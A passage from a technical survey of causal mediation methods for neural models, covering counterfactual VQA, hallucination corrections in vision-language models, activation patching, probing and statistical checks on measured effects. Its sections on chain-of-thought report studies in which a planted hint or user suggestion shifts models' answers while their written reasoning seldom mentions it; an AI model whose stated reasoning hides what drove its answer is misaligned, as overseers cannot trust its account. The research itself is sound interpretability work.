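In the causal graph, the question and the image each affect the answer directly. They also affect it together through a mediator, the "multi-modal knowledge" that a model extracts by combining them. Three neural networks, called branches, represent the three arrows into the answer. The question branch gives each possible answer a score q based on the question alone, the image branch a score v based on the image alone, and the fused branch a score k based on both. An ordinary VQA model has only the fused branch.

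A fusion function h turns the three scores into one. In the version called SUM, it is

h(q, v, k) = log σ(q + v + k),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. A second version, Harmonic, multiplies the three values σ(q), σ(v) and σ(k) instead of adding the scores. The training loss covers the combined score and also the question and image branches separately, so each of those two branches learns to guess the answer as well as it can from one modality.

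Finding the question's direct effect also requires scores for the case where the model has the question but no image. A neural network cannot process a missing image, so Niu and colleagues substitute a constant c, which is the same for every answer. It replaces v, and also k, because there is no image to combine with the question. This constant is the no-treatment baseline, and it represents a blind guess because it favours no answer over any other. Training sets c so that the question-only scores are about as concentrated on a few answers as the full scores.

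The effects are then

TE = h(q, v, k) − h(c, c, c),

NDE = h(q, c, c) − h(c, c, c),

TIE = TE − NDE = h(q, v, k) − h(q, c, c).

The model gives the answer with the highest TIE, which is how much an answer's score rises when the model receives the picture as well as the question. TIE includes the picture's own direct effect, which Niu and colleagues do not try to remove.

### Yellow or green

Suppose a model sees green bananas, the question asks their colour, and c is 0. The branch scores below are invented.

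| | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Question branch (q) | 2 | −1 |
| Image branch (v) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fused branch (k) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary score, log σ(q + v + k) | log σ(2.5) = −0.08 | log σ(1) = −0.31 |
| Question-only score, log σ(q + 2c) | log σ(2) = −0.13 | log σ(−1) = −1.31 |
| TIE | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The ordinary score favours yellow. Most of yellow's score was already there without the picture, so after the subtraction green wins easily.

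The subtraction also puts answers that the question already favours at a disadvantage. If h added the three scores, q would drop out and the TIE would be v + k − 2c. But log σ flattens out as scores get higher, so an answer that the question favours has little room to rise. Suppose the picture supported both colours equally, with v + k = 1 for each. The TIE would be 0.08 for yellow and 0.62 for green, so the model would choose green, the less expected colour. Yellow's TIE can never exceed 0.13 in this example, however clearly the picture shows yellow bananas, while green's TIE passes that level once its v + k reaches about 0.18. Training does not correct this tendency, because the losses apply to the scores before the subtraction.

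### RUBi and Learned-Mixin as special cases

Two earlier methods also train a question-only branch but discard it before testing. Cadene and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *RUBi*. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) proposed the other, Learned-Mixin, in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. Neither has an image branch, and they combine the remaining scores differently during training:

RUBi: h(q, k) = k · σ(q),

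Learned-Mixin: h(q, k) = log σ(k) + w · log σ(q),

where w is a weight that the network sets for each example. At test time, both methods answer from k alone.

Niu and colleagues show that this is the same as answering by the natural indirect effect, which keeps the question at its no-treatment value and changes only the mediator. For RUBi,

NIE = k · σ(c) − c · σ(c) = σ(c) · (k − c).

Since c is the same for every answer and σ(c) is positive, this ranks the answers in the same order as k. The NIE for Learned-Mixin is log σ(k) plus terms that are the same for every answer, so it also ranks them in that order.

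The total indirect effect (TIE) keeps the question in place, and for RUBi it is (k − c) · σ(q). Niu and colleagues prefer it because a question's wording can usefully narrow the choice of answers. For example, when the question is whether something is large or small, RUBi tends to answer "yes" or "no", whereas their method picks one of the two sizes. Replacing the NIE with the TIE raised RUBi's accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69% on the benchmark described below.

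Keeping the question can also bring the shortcut back. With the banana scores and c = 0, RUBi's TIE is 0.44 for yellow and 0.40 for green, although k alone is higher for green. With c = 1, the values are −0.44 and 0.13, so green scores higher, as it does with k alone. For Learned-Mixin, training failed to find a good value for the corresponding constant. Niu and colleagues report that the best value would have added over 8 points, but they judged this on the test set, so it is an upper limit on the gain a user could expect.

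The subtraction removes the useful narrowing along with the bias, because both belong to the question's direct effect. Some useful context survives because the fused branch also receives the question. But this also lets the fused branch learn that bananas are yellow and ignore the picture, as networks that rely greedily on one modality do. The method removes only the bias that the question branch has captured, so it would count the fused branch's shortcut as mediated signal.

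### Results on a benchmark with changed answers

The main test was VQA-CP v2, which rearranges the questions of VQA v2 so that the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. A model that has memorised the common answers from training should do badly on it. The figures below are for S-MRL, an image-question network from 2019, with SUM fusion.

| | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
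|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.09% | 41.39% | 12.46% | 41.60% |
| Trained with extra branches, answering from the fused branch | 48.27% | 74.60% | 20.96% | 41.96% |
| Trained with extra branches, answering by TIE | 55.05% | 90.61% | 21.50% | 45.61% |

Training with the extra branches accounts for 11.18 points of the improvement and the subtraction for 6.78. Most of the gain from subtraction comes from yes/no questions, which improved by 16 points, while number questions improved by about half a point. On the ordinary VQA v2, accuracy fell from 63.10% to 60.94%. With another network, UpDn, accuracy on VQA v2 was 63.48% without the method and 63.54% with it, and accuracy on VQA-CP v2 rose from 37.69% to 53.55%.

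In *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, Teney and colleagues (2020) object that researchers know how VQA-CP's answers differ between training and test. Answers that are common in training tend to be rare in the test, so a method can score higher by favouring answers that were rare in training, without making better use of the picture. They also criticise choosing a method's settings on the test set.

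Niu and colleagues' supplementary results support this objection. They held out 8,000 examples from the training set, on which the usual answers still applied. S-MRL with the subtraction scored 66.24% on the yes/no questions in this held-out set, compared with 90.61% on those in the test set. A model that answered from the picture should have scored about the same on both, unless the test questions were much easier. No method in their comparison exceeded 83% on the yes/no questions of VQA v2. The most likely explanation is that the subtraction favours the less expected answer, as in the banana example. With only two possible answers, lowering the score of the expected one is often enough to select the other.

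Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) raise a different objection in *A Negative Case Analysis of Visual Grounding Methods for VQA*. They studied methods that train a model to focus on the parts of an image people consider relevant. Training on irrelevant or random parts brought similar gains on VQA-CP. They attribute these gains to regularisation: the extra task kept the model from fitting the training answers too closely. Their experiments did not cover counterfactual VQA. Regularisation might explain much of the rise from 37.09% to 48.27%, but not the further rise to 55.05%, because the last step changes only how the model picks its answer.

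Niu and colleagues also test a simple method from Teney and colleagues that pairs questions with random images during training. With UpDn, it scored 55.37% on VQA-CP v2, slightly more than the subtraction did with the same network. But it scored only 57.24% on VQA v2, about six points below ordinary UpDn, so the subtraction reduced accuracy less when the usual answers were right.

### What should stand for an absent input

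The result of the subtraction depends on c. The table repeats the banana example with different values.

| c | TIE for yellow | TIE for green | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.26 | Yellow |
| 1 | −0.06 | 0.00 | Green |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.00 | Green |
| −3 | 3.94 | 6.69 | Green |

When c is large, the question-only score is close to zero for every answer, so subtracting it changes almost nothing. When c is very negative, the method subtracts nearly the whole of q + 2c, because log σ(x) is almost equal to x for very negative x. Yellow therefore still loses 3 points more than green, although Niu and colleagues argue that a very negative c also leaves the bias in place because the question-only score heads towards minus infinity for every answer. The constant thus controls how strongly the method penalizes answers that the question alone favours. Matching the concentration of the two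 sets of scores is a reasonable way to choose c, but the definition of a natural direct effect does not require that value.

Niu and colleagues also tried baselines that differ between answers. With SUM fusion, S-MRL's accuracy fell from 55.05% with a uniform baseline to 38.06% with one that followed the frequency of answers in the training data. Its accuracy on yes/no questions fell from 90.61% to 41.43%, about where it had been before any correction. When training could set the baseline freely for each answer, overall accuracy was only 27.52%. Niu and colleagues defend the uniform baseline by arguing that a person who knew nothing about the question or the picture would guess at random. That is plausible, but a person who knew which answers were common would guess differently, as in the frequency-based baseline, which scored 17 points lower.

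The baseline can differ by task. *Mitigating Modality Bias in Multi-modal Entity Alignment from a Causal Perspective* (Su, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) addresses the task of matching entries that describe the same thing in two databases, such as "Steve_Jobs" and "Steven_Paul_Jobs". Images are the suspect modality because models tend to match entries whose images look alike. But in one test set, 86.3% of the correct pairs had an image similarity below 0.5, out of a maximum of 1.

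Their scores measure similarity, so zero is a natural value for an absent input. But they multiply the image-only score by an adjustable factor β before subtracting it, so the result is the total indirect effect only when β is 1. If a model just added its three scores, setting β to 1 would be the same as deleting the image branch, and a smaller β would only give images less weight.

### Subtraction in vision-language models

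Recent vision-language models have no separate question branch to read off. Text and image information pass through the same network, so researchers obtain something like a question-only score by running the model again with a spoiled image. Leng and colleagues (2024) do this in visual contrastive decoding. If L is the model's score for the next word given the real image, and L′ the score given a distorted one, their method uses

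(1 + α)L − αL′ = L + α(L − L′),

where α sets the strength of the correction. The difference L − L′ is similar to the TIE in counterfactual VQA, since both compare a question with its picture to the same question without a usable one. Here the ordinary score L also remains in the formula, which preserves more of the question's useful context.

#### Treble Counterfactual VLMs

Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Treble Counterfactual VLMs*, set out to reduce hallucination, in which a model describes things that are not in the picture. Their graph resembles the one for counterfactual VQA, with text t, image v and a fused mediator F. They define the direct effect of the image as

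Y(t, v, F(t, v)) − Y(t, v\*, F(t, v\*)),

where v\* is an altered image. The mediator changes along with the image here, so this is a total effect. A natural direct effect would keep F(t, v\*) in both terms. The formula has the same form as the TIE that Niu and colleagues use to choose answers, so what one method keeps as signal, the other treats as bias.

Li and colleagues compare the model's internal activations rather than its answers. They hide random parts of 50 images, record how the activations shift, and extract the main direction of the shift. For text, they compare accurate captions with versions to which a GPT model has added invented details. These edits change the captions' meaning, so the difference includes mediated signal. For the combined effect, they compare activations for a black image with activations for no image. They then add the resulting directions to the model's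 activations when it answers a question.

They tested two models from 2023, LLaVA 1.5 and InstructBLIP. One benchmark, POPE, consists of questions about whether a given object is in a picture, and in half of them the object is absent. LLaVA's accuracy rose from 83.49% to 89.10% when the absent objects were chosen at random, and from 76.03% to 81.70% when they were ones that often appear alongside objects in the picture.

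These gains mainly reflect more correct "yes" answers rather than fewer hallucinations. On the harder questions, LLaVA's recall, the share of present objects that it recognised, rose from 76.80% to 87.27%. Together with the reported precision, this implies that the share of absent objects it reported as present fell by only about one point, from roughly 24%.

A second benchmark, MMHal-Bench, has longer answers, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. The hallucination rate fell from 64.58% to 45.83% with directions estimated from 50 images, but only to 50.00% with 100 images. More images should give a more precise estimate if the method is estimating a stable direct effect. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the difference between the two settings is four answers and may be chance. Still, it suggests that some of the 50-image setting's advantage comes from choosing that setting on the questions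 used to evaluate it.

#### CausalMM

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Modality Prior-Induced Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, spoil the model's attention instead of its input. Attention determines how much each part of the input contributes to later calculations. Their method, CausalMM, runs the model with damaged attention in the image encoder, and again with damaged attention in the language model. If L is the ordinary score for a word, and L₁ and L₂ are its scores in those two runs, the corrected score is

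L + γ[(L − L₁) + (L − L₂)],

where γ sets the strength of the correction.

Zhou and colleagues describe a model's built-in expectations as confounders that influence both its attention and its answer, and they justify CausalMM as an adjustment for confounding. That description fits poorly, because the expectations are part of the model's weights and do not vary between runs. Since the researchers set the attention themselves, they have no confounding to adjust for. CausalMM makes more sense as another subtraction with its own no-treatment baseline. The choice of baseline matters here too, and random attention worked better than uniform, reversed or shuffled attention.

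On the hardest POPE questions about photographs from COCO, a standard image collection, the correction raised LLaVA 1.5's score from 78.63% to 83.70%, compared with 81.10% for visual contrastive decoding. Hallucination did fall in this case, as the reported precision and recall imply that the model claimed to see about 11% of absent objects, down from about 15%. But when GPT-4o rated longer answers, the overall score rose only from 84.7 to 85.0. Zhou and colleagues also show a case where the model wrongly reports strawberry yogurt in a fridge both with and without the correction.

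### Newer models without the picture

The models in those tests date from 2023 and 2024. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including several from 2025 and 2026, on 273 multiple-choice questions that came with text, sound, and images or video frames. They also removed parts of the input. The table shows four of the models. Random guessing would score 25%.

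| Model | Everything | Blank images | All text, no images or sound | Question and options only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.15% | 70.98% | 40.77% | 34.48% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.39% | 62.76% | 39.06% | 29.34% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.63% | 58.11% | 43.11% | 37.82% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.40% | 57.83% | 47.80% | 30.66% |

Blank images lowered the 14 models' scores by 8.6 to 15.6 points. The sound and text can still contain the answer, so the remaining scores are not evidence of a shortcut. The last column is closer to the question-only score in counterfactual VQA. Its scores ranged from 28.0% to 38.2%, so the wording of the questions and options raised scores 3 to 13 points above chance.

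This direct effect is modest compared with the shortcuts available in early VQA data, partly because Kang and colleagues favoured questions that seemed to need all three modalities and discarded those whose text gave the answer away. Models may be able to guess more of the answers on ordinary benchmarks.

A model's accuracy without a picture also does not show how it behaves with one. It might rely on the wording only when it has no picture. Or it might score at chance without a picture, yet still give the expected answer when a picture contradicts it. The altered images that Sun and colleagues used test this second possibility directly.

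The results also show that a noisy image and a blank one are not interchangeable baselines for a missing image. Kang and colleagues report that damaged images hurt all 14 models more than blank ones, by 1.93 points on average. Yet in their accuracy figures, nine of the 14 scored higher with heavy visual noise, the most harmful of the image corruptions, than with blank images. The reported average may come from a different set of corruptions. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 70.37% with noise and 58.11% without an image, so subtracting its score with a noisy image would remove much of the signal the model still gets from the picture.

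The effect of one input also depended on the state of the other. When the images were very noisy, deleting 30% of the words hurt all 14 models by 0.5 to 3.6 points more than deleting 70% did. Kang and colleagues suggest that models may rely less on text that is obviously damaged. If so, the direct effect of one modality, measured with the other blocked, may differ from its effect in normal use.

Blocking a whole modality cannot reveal a shortcut that lies within it. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-HalBench*, look for shortcuts inside images by replacing one object with another that rarely appears in the same setting. They made 1,387 edited images from 757 photographs, discarding poor edits by hand. In one case they replaced a skier with a bear, left the skis in place, and asked models whether the picture contained skis. A model that recognised the skis under the person but not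 under the bear had used the person as a clue. The models they tested were susceptible to such clues to varying degrees. A question-only score would miss this mistake, because the model makes it only when given the picture.

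## Intervening on the mediator inside the model

Analysts who edit an input or blank out a modality have to assume how the change affects the meaning. Researchers with access to a model's internals can avoid that assumption by letting the input change freely, finding the part of the network that represents its meaning, and resetting that part to its state before the change.

Researchers intervene on the mediator by activation patching. They save activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes, from one run and write them into another. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) treats "activation patching" as a synonym for "causal mediation analysis".

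### From four runs to the effects

The analyst picks an activation M as the candidate mediator, runs the model on a reference input and on a changed one, and stores M each time. Two further runs swap the stored values. If some activation held the meaning of the reviews in the earlier example, the runs would give the four probabilities in that example's table:

| Input | Activation written in | Outcome | Probability |
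|---|---|---|---|
| Flat complaint | None | Y(0, M(0)) | 0.20 |
| Excited praise | None | Y(1, M(1)) | 0.95 |
| Excited praise | From the flat complaint | Y(1, M(0)) | 0.50 |
| Flat complaint | From the excited praise | Y(0, M(1)) | 0.60 |

Subtraction then gives the NDE, TIE and NIE as before. The analyst has to show that M represents the meaning, rather than write an excited complaint and hope that its meaning matches the flat one's. Any effect that bypasses M counts as direct, so if M misses part of the meaning, the direct effect will include some meaning-based signal.

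### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this procedure to GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. Given the words "The nurse said that", the smaller models tend to continue with "she". The researchers measured this with the ratio y of the probability of "he" to the probability of "she". In their worked example, y is 3.1% / 22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises it to 31.5% / 2.4%, or about 13.1. They define each effect as a proportional change:

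TE = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 92.6,

NDE = y(man, M(nurse)) / y(nurse) − 1,

NIE = y(nurse, M(man)) / y(nurse) − 1.

They then average over many prompts. The stereotype lies in the low starting ratio for "nurse". A large total effect is not in itself a fault, because the edit changes the meaning and "he" is the right pronoun for a man. Patching shows which components carry the information that shifts the model's choice of pronoun.

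Training creates the effect. On 2,873 prompts about professions, the small GPT-2 model had an average total effect of 112.28, compared with 0.12 for the same network with random weights. Dividing by a small starting ratio inflates these averages, which may partly explain why the effect was 129.36 for professions stereotyped as female and only 15.16 for those stereotyped as male.

The researchers also patched attention heads, the units that control how much each word draws on the words before it. In sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they changed "she" to "he". Patching 10 of the small model's 144 heads had as large an indirect effect as patching all of them. The other 134 may still have mattered, because many heads reduced the effect and partly offset what others contributed.

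For the heads, the NDE and NIE added up to roughly the total effect. As in the review example, this happens when the input and mediator hardly interact, which Vig and colleagues had no reason to expect in such a non-linear system.

### Finding a candidate and testing it

In the profession prompts, a single word carries the gender information, so the researchers knew where to look. The meaning of a whole question has no such obvious location. A common way to search for it is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations.

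A probe can score well even when the language model doesn't represent the meaning being probed, because the probe may learn the task itself. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) tests for this using a language model trained on short programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training text gave only the robot's first and last positions, and the probe had to recover the positions in between, which are the meaning of the partial program. A second probe was trained on a different set of meanings for the same commands, chosen to be at least as easy to learn. If the first probe is more accurate, the difference must come from the language model's representations. The first probe was more accurate, but a model can represent a meaning without using it to answer.

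*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) sets out a fuller series of tests. The candidate mediator is a pattern in the activations that may carry a model's intermediate conclusions. Several tests compare an intervention on this pattern with a sham, a similar intervention aimed elsewhere. The results below are for Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K-Platinum) and on questions that require looking up several documents (HotpotQA). The figures are in percentage points, except for the timing scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

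| Test | What it measures | Arithmetic | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | How well the candidate predicts the result before any reasoning appears | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Necessity | Loss from removing the candidate | 9.5 | 5.6 |
| Sufficiency | Gain from writing the correct value into a failing run | 7.0 | 3.2 |
| Specificity | Margin over the strongest sham | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Corrupted text | Loss from corrupting the written reasoning while preserving the candidate | 1.7 | 5.7 |

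Timing is weak evidence by itself, since an early signal might reflect only how hard the problem is. The interventions provide stronger evidence. On arithmetic, removing the internal state did far more damage than corrupting the written steps. On the document task, where the model had to follow a visible search plan, the two did about equal damage. Wang concludes that researchers should study internal states by default but expect written text to matter more when the task depends on it. The specificity margins are only a few points, and the tables give no confidence intervals, so the contrast between the tasks is better supported than the exact size of any effect.

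### More mediation from the wrong directions

A candidate can have a large indirect effect and still represent something other than what the analyst is looking for. In an example from *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026), models read either "The grass is definitely purple" or an unverified rumour to that effect, then answered a question about the colour of grass. In one set of these prompts, Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim 90% of the time with the confident wording and 14% with the rumour.

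To find how the model represents this authority, they used prompts in which the claim was true. They averaged the activations under each wording and took the difference between the two averages. This difference defines a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across many activations. When the claim is true, the model gives the same answer under both wordings, so the direction is less likely to encode the choice between "purple" and "green".

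Adding four times this difference to the rumour prompts raised the rate of following the claim from 14% to 76%. This shows that the direction can steer the model, but the test used an exaggerated value. Similarly, Yu, Chen and colleagues, in *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, turn a model's attention to images up or down. They call the result a total causal effect, but they do not change the input, so they measure the mediator's effect on the output.

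To test mediation, Shih and colleagues exchanged only naturally occurring values. If h is an activation in the recipient run, s the direction scaled to length 1, and z = s·h the activation's position along it, the patched activation is

h′ = h + (z\* − z)s,

where z\* is the position in the matching prompt with the other wording. Everything at right angles to the direction stays as it was. They made this swap at eight layers in turn, because a swap at a single layer had a smaller effect.

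#### Reading the gap closure

Let p(H) and p(L) be the rates of following the claim under high and low authority. Let p(L←H) be the rate for low-authority prompts with high-authority values written in, and p(H←L) the rate for the reverse. The reported measure is

gap closure = [(p(L←H) − p(L)) + (p(H) − p(H←L))] / (p(H) − p(L)).

The measure was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama and 30% for OLMo. A perfect mediator would score 200% rather than 100%, because with low authority as the reference, the numerator is the NIE plus the TIE. Halving the measure gives the indirect share averaged over the two ways of splitting the total effect, which is about 34% for Qwen, 28% for Llama and 15% for OLMo. Most of the effect of authority therefore still counts as direct.

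Swapping along random directions had almost no effect, but this is a weak control because many directions may have little to do with the answer. Shih and colleagues therefore also used directions that matched the ways real activations vary. In Qwen, the best direction in one such set reached about 5% on the halved scale, far below the authority direction. In another set, the best control came close to the authority direction in both Llama and OLMo. The evidence for a mediator specific to authority is therefore strong only for Qwen.

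#### What the extra directions copied

The researchers then added up to three more directions, taken from prompts in which claim and memory conflicted, and tested Qwen on 24 new subjects. The average indirect share rose from 32.6% with one direction to 69.1% with two, 75.5% with three and 83.6% with four. By itself, this would suggest that authority occupies several directions and that little of its effect is direct.

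The controls ruled out that reading. Shih and colleagues rebuilt the directions 99 times with the authority labels shuffled. Pairs of directions from shuffled labels did at least as well as the real pair in all 99 rebuilds, and sets of four did at least as well as the real set in 66. Adding the directions changed the model's choices, but correct authority labels were not needed to find directions with this effect.

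One possible explanation is that the directions carried the answer itself. Under the confident wording the model is usually about to answer "purple", so a wide enough set of directions will copy "purple" into the other run. Copying the whole final activation would reproduce the confident run's answer exactly, so the indirect share would be 100%, but the analyst would have learned nothing about what the model represents.

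Accurate probing did not guarantee a causal role either. A direction learned from facts about either states or countries distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly in the other subject. Yet swapping values along it at any single layer changed the model's choices by at most 3.8 percentage points, while changing the wording changed them by 45 to 49. Swaps at several layers might have had a larger effect, but the colour direction also worked poorly on questions about materials, closing 8.5% of the gap even with swaps at eight layers. A direction learned on materials closed 57.4%. An analyst who has located a mediator on one task should therefore test it again on the next.

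### Written reasoning as an observable mediator

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text also comes between the question and the answer, and finding it doesn't require a probe. An experimenter can change either the question or the reasoning while holding the other fixed.

Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, did both. One question asked whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the reasoning explained that the two represent different elements. The changed question asked about Neptune, and its reasoning pointed out that both are gods of the sea. The direct effect is the accuracy lost when the new question accompanies the old reasoning. The indirect effect is the accuracy lost when the old question accompanies the new reasoning. In percentage points, they were:

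| Task | ChatGPT, indirect / direct | GPT-4, indirect / direct |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense questions (StrategyQA) | 15.3 / 9.1 | 40.0 / 22.2 |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) | 56.3 / 1.0 | 21.0 / 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | 21.1 / 27.4 | 29.1 / 48.0 |

On arithmetic, ChatGPT's answer depended almost entirely on the written steps, while GPT-4's depended more on the question. Paul and colleagues read the outputs and found that GPT-4 had treated the altered steps as mistakes and gone on to reason correctly. Its large direct effect, which could suggest that the model ignored its reasoning and took a shortcut, therefore came partly from competence. The effect also passed partly through new text that the model wrote after the altered steps, so the experiment had not held all the written reasoning fixed.

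In this design the mediator is a piece of text, whereas in earlier examples it was the meaning of the input. A model can work through a question's meaning in its activations and write down little of what it did, and all of that computation then counts as part of the direct effect. Wang's arithmetic results fit this account. So does *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which found that a shared set of internal features had similar effects whether models reasoned in writing or answered immediately. Controls of matching size had much smaller effects.

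#### Changing only a hint

The direct effect is easier to interpret if the question stays the same and only an irrelevant hint changes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added a line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", choosing the option at random from those the model had not picked. Let x be the plain question, x_h the question with the hint, and c and c_h the reasoning that the model writes for each. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

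NDE = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)],

NIE = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)].

A direct effect here is much closer to a shortcut, because the hint is not reliable evidence about the answer. The researchers focused on reasoning that did not appear to mention the hint. In three small models, such reasoning still raised the probability of the hinted answer on every task. The direct effect was larger for Gemma on two of the three tasks, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two.

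A hint can influence an answer through reasoning that never mentions it. The evidence for this is imperfect because the model that checked for mentions had a recall of only 31%, so some of the texts classified as not mentioning the hint probably did. In Qwen3-32B, which is trained to reason at length, a hint hidden in the prompt's metadata had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.

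#### A 2026 test on reasoning models

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent models on stories in which someone describes a conflict and asks who was in the wrong. In one version of the prompt, the user adds, "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." With this addition, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 62.5%, and Gemma-4-E4B's fell from 76.2% to 72.6%. In samples of 500 responses, DeepSeek acknowledged the suggestion in 113 and Gemma in 4, according to a keyword search and manual check.

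Those losses are total effects, since the models wrote new responses each time. To isolate a direct effect, Im and colleagues fed the same finished response to a model under both prompts and compared its next-word predictions at every position. Because the earlier text is fixed, any difference is a direct effect of the suggestion on the next word. But in normal use the model continues from whatever word it chooses, so a direct effect on an early word can become an indirect effect on the final answer. The experiment therefore does not show how much of DeepSeek's 9.8-point loss bypassed the reasoning.

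Activation patching located part of the route. Swapping activations at the words of the final question and at "filler" positions, such as line breaks and punctuation, removed 16.2% of the difference in Gemma's predictions and 19.3% in DeepSeek's. Across the patching tests, the chosen positions had about 2 to 8 times the effect of the same number of random ones. Over 80% of the difference remained, so most of the route is still unknown.

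The direction of the change in accuracy helps distinguish hidden computation from a shortcut. GPT-4's direct effect kept answers right when the written steps were wrong, which suggests hidden computation. The user's suggestion made answers less accurate, as one would expect of a shortcut.

### Unnatural activations and scattered meanings

A patched run can combine activations that would never occur together. If an experimenter copies an activation from a complaint into a run on a favourable review, later layers receive conflicting information, and the output may partly reflect that conflict. Editing an input so that it no longer resembles the training data causes a similar problem.

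An intervention can produce realistic activations and still fail to reproduce the model's predictions. Im and colleagues trained small networks to convert a model's activations under one prompt into its activations under another. For DeepSeek, a network trained to match the activations recovered 20.4% of the difference in predictions between the two prompts. A network trained to match the predictions recovered 47.8%, although it reproduced the activations less closely. For Gemma, matching the activations could make the predictions worse than leaving the activations unchanged.

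A representation may also have backup copies. Suppose a model stores the meaning of a review in two places, and its output rises from 0.20 to 0.80 if either place registers praise. An analyst who knows of only one place holds it at "complaint" and changes the review to praise. The output still rises to 0.80, so the NDE appears to be 0.60, the whole total effect, even though all of that effect passes through the meaning. The direct effect includes the effect of any mediator missing from the graph, which here is the second copy. Leaving the review as a complaint and writing "praise" into the known place gives an NIE of 0.60 as well. The two effects add up to twice the total effect, so the analyst should suspect a second copy.

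The mistake is harder to notice when many components each make a small contribution. Vig and colleagues patched the neurons of the small GPT-2 model one at a time, and the indirect effects added up to 4.0. Patching all the neurons together gave an indirect effect of 112.3. They describe this as synergy, but because they measure effects as ratios, the gap could appear without any special interaction among the neurons. Suppose 100 neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.047. Their separate effects would add up to 4.7, but together they would multiply the ratio by about 99, which is an effect of 98. Holding any one of them fixed would leave a direct effect of about 93.

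Patching more of the network reduces this error but brings back the problem of copying the answer. When Vig and colleagues patched every neuron at the profession word, the direct effect was zero by definition, because the rest of the prompt had not changed.

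## Checking whether a measured direct effect is real

A measured direct effect can come from chance, from how an analyst averaged the results, from one odd edit or from an unnoticed change in meaning. Even if checks rule these out, the effect may not reflect a spurious correlation that the model learned. CodeSCM edited the form of coding prompts and recorded the change in accuracy, and its results are detailed enough to illustrate most of the checks.

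### Sampling error

Each problem accounts for 0.61 percentage points of accuracy on HumanEval+, which has 164 problems, and 2.86 points on the Python part of CoderEval, which has 35. When Gupta and colleagues split the examples in the HumanEval+ prompts, GPT-4 Turbo lost 2.44 points, a net loss of four problems.

Whether that is more than chance depends on how many problems changed in each direction. The model attempts the same problems before and after the edit, so an analyst can use McNemar's test for paired results. The test ignores problems whose result stayed the same. If the edit had no systematic effect, each of the others would be equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right, like a coin toss. Suppose the edit broke four problems and fixed none. The probability of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

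p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125.

If the edit broke ten problems and fixed six, the net loss is still four, but p is about 0.45. Neither result meets the usual threshold of 0.05. The smallest change that can meet it is six problems, all in the same direction. Six problems are 3.66 percentage points on HumanEval+ and 17.14 on the Python part of CoderEval. No direct effect on the CoderEval problems exceeded a net change of three, so none could be significant, however the gains and losses were split.

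WizardCoder's loss of 12.20 points on HumanEval+ is much stronger evidence of a real effect. The model solved 20 fewer problems after the edit, and p stays below 0.05 unless it also solved more than about 35 problems that it had failed before.

Gupta and colleagues report only net changes, averaged over three runs. Repeating the runs reduces the variation from a model's random choice of words, but it doesn't show how the result would change with a different set of problems. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), which tests models on multiple-choice questions, reports the numbers of broken and fixed questions separately. It also uses the Holm correction to account for making 36 comparisons on each benchmark. CodeSCM has 42 direct effects, so about two could have p-values below 0.05 by chance even if no edit did anything. Under the Holm correction, the smallest of the 42 p-values must be below 0.05/42,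 or about 0.0012, the next below 0.05/41, and so on until one fails.

Keeping the results for each problem also reduces the number of test items needed. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined 40 pairs from a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as McNemar's paired test. The reduction grows with the correlation between the two sets of results, so it may be larger when both sets come from one model, before and after a small edit.

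### Effects that average to zero

An edit can change every answer and still have an average effect of zero. This problem arises in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas, 2023), which studies natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the paper's examples, both sentences share a context and differ in one term. For instance, "I do not have any sugar" implies "I do not have any brown sugar".

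Two features determine the right answer and serve as the mediators. One is which of the two terms is broader. The other is the context's monotonicity, which is whether it lets us infer the broader term from the narrower one or the reverse. Any effect of the wording that bypasses these features is an unwanted direct effect.

The 2023 paper defines a total effect as the average prediction after an edit minus the average prediction before it. A reviewer used a toy case to show what can go wrong. Suppose there are two contexts and two orders of the terms, all four combinations are equally common, and the model is perfect, so it outputs 1 ("follows") exactly when the order suits the context.

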